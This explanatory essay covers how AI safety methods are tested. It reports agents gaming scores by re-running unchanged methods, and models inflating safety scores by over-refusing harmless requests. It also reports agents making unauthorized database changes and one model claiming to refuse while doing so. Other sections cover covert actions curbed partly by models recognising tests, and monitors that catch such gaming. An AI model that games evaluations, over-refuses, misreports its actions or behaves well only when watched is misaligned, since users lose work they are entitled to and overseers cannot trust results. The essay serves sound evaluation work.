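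Searching with several benchmarks seems to have been essential. In a separate experiment, agents used only one benchmark to try to reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is reading. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two unused benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other, where it did worse than no training. Three other teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a single benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods produced almost no average change on others.

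Some of these single-benchmark gains came from models refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. The worst of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Such models would have ranked among the best on a safety score alone.

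The main study also checked whether the methods damaged general ability, but the check could detect only large losses. Each benchmark had 200 to 300 questions, and a method failed only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but no single fall was large enough to count as a failure. If the training had no effect on this ability, ten falls out of ten would be as unlikely as the ten wins on the hidden benchmark. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they share the same prompts and some share a model, but together they suggest that the training weakens this ability.

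Anthropic published the work on its website as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The arXiv title, which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", fits the evidence better. The study shows that agents can reduce failures for which good tests already exist, on the models and time scales it examined.

### The best of 150 attempts

The agents also beat 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise each method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But the humans submitted a method once, without seeing any results, while the agents could test and improve theirs.

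Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best score among 150 equally good methods would be about 5 points too high. That is far too little to explain a lead of 65 points, but it could easily affect which of the agents' methods came first.

To test how well a method's rank predicted its audit results, the researchers chose methods from different places in the ranking for two failures and ran 100 Petri audits on each method. Lower scores are safer.

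| Place in the agents' ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom-ranked and middle-ranked methods. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one, and a method near the bottom did worse than no training, despite a slight gain on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know why progress leveled off. Small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do, or benchmark gains beyond that point may not reflect anything that matters to the audit. With only four methods for each failure, the gains may also have continued but been too small to detect.

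*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a small study outside safety, found something similar when it compared two coding agents on recordings of Quran recitation. One agent's error score was six to ten times better than the other's on the data they were optimising. Their scores did not differ significantly on held-out data, so the extra optimisation neither helped nor did harm.

An agent can also get a better score without improving anything. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts in Chen and colleagues' study as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had simply run an unchanged method again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its working notes as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A single re-run reached the top three for its failure, and it was of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result. (Like the publisher who tried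 one programme twenty times, an agent that keeps only its best run has learnt very little from it.)

The monitor probably caught most such cases because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A more secretive agent would be harder to catch. A human researcher who tries several seeds and reports the best one leaves even less trace, unless required to keep a log.

Selection can also hide side effects. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored ten failures together and rejected any method that made the model significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The winner barely passed, with a refusal score of 1.047 and a confidence interval that began at 1.024, which was also the limit. The highest-scoring method had more than twice the winner's safety score but refused too much. When refusing more is the easiest way to raise the safety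 score, the best method that passes is likely to be one whose refusals the test happened to underestimate. The sensible remedy is to measure the winner's refusals again on new conversations.

In another experiment from the same study, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained a production-scale model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, their best version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the half-point gain in the April study, but the agents searched directly on the large model, so it doesn't show that a method found on a small model will transfer. They also used Petri to guide the search, so it was no longer a held-out test.

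### One clean run

Many safety tests run each task only once, which is a particular problem for agents because they can delete files or change records as well as write text. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models repeated attempts at 20 office tasks in a simulated business database, for a total of 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to check for harmful changes the agent was not authorized to make.

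No model did damage on every run of any task. Among 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage at least once, a single run did no damage 80% of the time on average. The average was 57.5% for five combinations from models that Khurdi had set aside until the end. He had planned to treat that second result as confirmation only if it covered at least eight combinations, and he reports that it did not.

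The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, where in 5 of 32 runs (16%) it made a change without waiting for the required approval. An agent that never does damage is only 1.2 times as likely to produce a clean run as one that does damage 16% of the time. It would take about 18 clean runs to reject a 16% failure rate at the usual 5% level. But the true rate could be as low as 5%, in which case it would take about 55.

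The 80% figure may be too low for agents that sometimes do damage, because a combination entered the calculation only if it did damage during the test. A task that goes wrong 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of going wrong at least once in eight runs. But Khurdi designed the tasks so that agents would sometimes fail, so his results don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

His method also caught damage that a judge reading only the agents' replies would have missed. In 12 of 16 runs, one model said it was refusing to make the unapproved change but made it anyway.

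The same problem affects ordinary chatbots. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared conventional scores, based on three answers to each prompt, with failure rates over many answers to the same prompts. Models with similar conventional scores could have quite different failure rates. The settings may explain part of the difference, because the conventional test used the least random setting and the longer test also used more random ones. Many products use the more random settings, though. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers and gives a million answers a day will fail about 1,000 times a day, and three answers per prompt will rarely reveal it.

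Repeating one test can't show whether it was the right test. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks test different skills, such as resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests. But a developer who reports only the benchmark on which a new method did best leaves out results that might support a different conclusion.

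### When a model recognises the test

A safety method can also appear to work because the model has become better at recognising tests, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, just as a driver who slows down only at speed cameras will have a perfect record at the cameras. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal how the model behaves elsewhere.

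The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to think through a set of written principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions, such as secretly withholding important information. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

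However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers altered this reasoning to see whether it affected what the models did next. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning described the situation as a test, and more common when it described the situation as real. Awareness of being tested was therefore at least part of the cause of the good behaviour.

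Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if o3 recognised nearly all the tests. If the training did nothing except help o3 recognise tests, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognised one, it would have had to recognise about 97% of them to bring the rate of covert action down from 13% to 0.4%. A smaller increase in awareness could still make the training look better than it was. If o3 recognised 80% of the tests and never acted covertly in those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 2% when it thought the situation was real.

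Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised alignment tests and behaved unusually well when it did. Researchers also suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this recognition, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the model mentioning that it is being tested, but suppressing internal activity may have other effects on the model too.

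In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues had a judge score each conversation for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and they rejected any method that made those signs significantly more common. This prevents agents from winning by teaching a model to announce that it has spotted a test, but it can't detect a model that recognises the test and doesn't mention it.

### What a staged release can reveal

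Real use avoids some of these problems because people are using the model for their own purposes, not to test it. Developers therefore often release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to a small group of customers, and later to everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model that works on tasks for long periods, and later restoring it in a limited form. Internal stages are especially valuable for models of this kind because a benchmark that takes minutes can't show what an agent will do on the second day of a project.

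A rollout stage can reveal failures that are common, obvious and quick to appear. It can also show whether people find the safeguards so annoying that they switch them off. Measuring how much a new safeguard helps still requires a control group, such as a random half of the users in that stage who keep the old version.

Small tests are likely to miss rare failures. If 10,000 tasks pass without a serious incident, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 3 in 10,000. If the full release handles ten million tasks a day, that result is compatible with up to 3,000 incidents a day. Comparing two safeguards takes even more data. The developer would need about 470,000 tasks with each safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in incidents from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 20,000.

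Retraining the model between stages makes its earlier record weaker evidence, as software updates do for Waymo's cars. Changes outside the model can matter too, since an agent that was safe when it could only read email may not be safe once it can send it.

Some behaviour depends on scale itself. During an internal stage, staff may be able to read all 50 of a monitor's daily warnings, but nobody will read all 50,000 after a full release. If the monitor worked because people followed up every warning, it would then stop working, even though its software hadn't changed. Large numbers of agents may also interact in ways that a few do not, and criminals have more reason to attack a product that millions of people use. Evidence Action had a similar problem when it expanded its small, closely supervised migration programme into a large one run by loan officers.

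### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, 2026) argues that automated research could make safety work much faster, but could also produce wrong results faster than people can check them. Chen and colleagues summarise the paper as saying that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors go undetected.

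Such errors could lead to false confidence. Suppose, for example, that agents produce 100 safety findings, of which 70 are sound, 20 contain obvious mistakes and 10 contain subtle ones. Human reviewers catch 18 of the obvious mistakes and one of the subtle ones. They approve the other 81 findings, of which 11 are wrong. Developers then train the agents to produce work that reviewers approve, and the obvious mistakes disappear. Reviewers now find almost nothing to object to, so they trust the agents more and check less. But the subtle mistakes remain, and the training may have made them more common, since it rewarded any error that a reviewer missed.

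Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly so that a benchmark could decide whether each fix worked, and the result wouldn't depend on whether a reviewer found the agent's argument convincing. The fixes held up on a hidden benchmark and in audits that had played no part in choosing the fixes. This is good evidence that automated safety research can produce more than convincing nonsense.

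It is much weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure, which worry Bowkis and his co-authors most. Chen and colleagues accept this limit, noting that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were minor in earlier models, and that others may appear only during days of independent work. In those cases, agents have nothing to optimise and no held-out test to correct them.

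The boundary between measurable and unmeasurable problems is also less clear than it sounds. The task in the April study had a numerical score, but agents found ways to raise it that none of the researchers had foreseen. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries, but it could do so only because people could still understand the methods. The August study would have counted models that refused nearly everything as successes if the researchers hadn't thought to measure refusals. So the case for automation is reasonably strong when the failure is well understood and the likely side effects are known, and it gets weaker as either becomes less true.

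### A protocol for testing a safety method

A developer with a promising result from a small test can do the following before relying on it.

1. **Use several seeds.** Train the model at least five times with the new method and report the average and the spread, not the best run. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing five trained models with five controls gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a gain of 3 points could easily be luck. For agents, repeat each task as well.
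2. **Keep an untreated comparison.** Give the control models the same amount of ordinary training without the safety method, and test both groups on the same prompts with the same judge. Measure refusals of harmless requests and general ability too, with enough questions to detect a loss that would matter.
3. **Log every attempt.** Record failed methods, repeated runs and changes of settings automatically, so that a reader can see whether the result is the best of 3 or the best of 150.
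4. **Save one test until the end.** Use some benchmarks for the search, another to choose the winner, and a third that nobody has used for anything. It should involve different situations, and people should check a sample of the grades. Once a result from it has influenced a decision, find a new one for next time.
5. **Test again after each change to the model.** Repeat the comparison after further training, on a larger model, and when the model gets new tools or permissions. Start each new version with a limited release, even if the previous version had a clean record.
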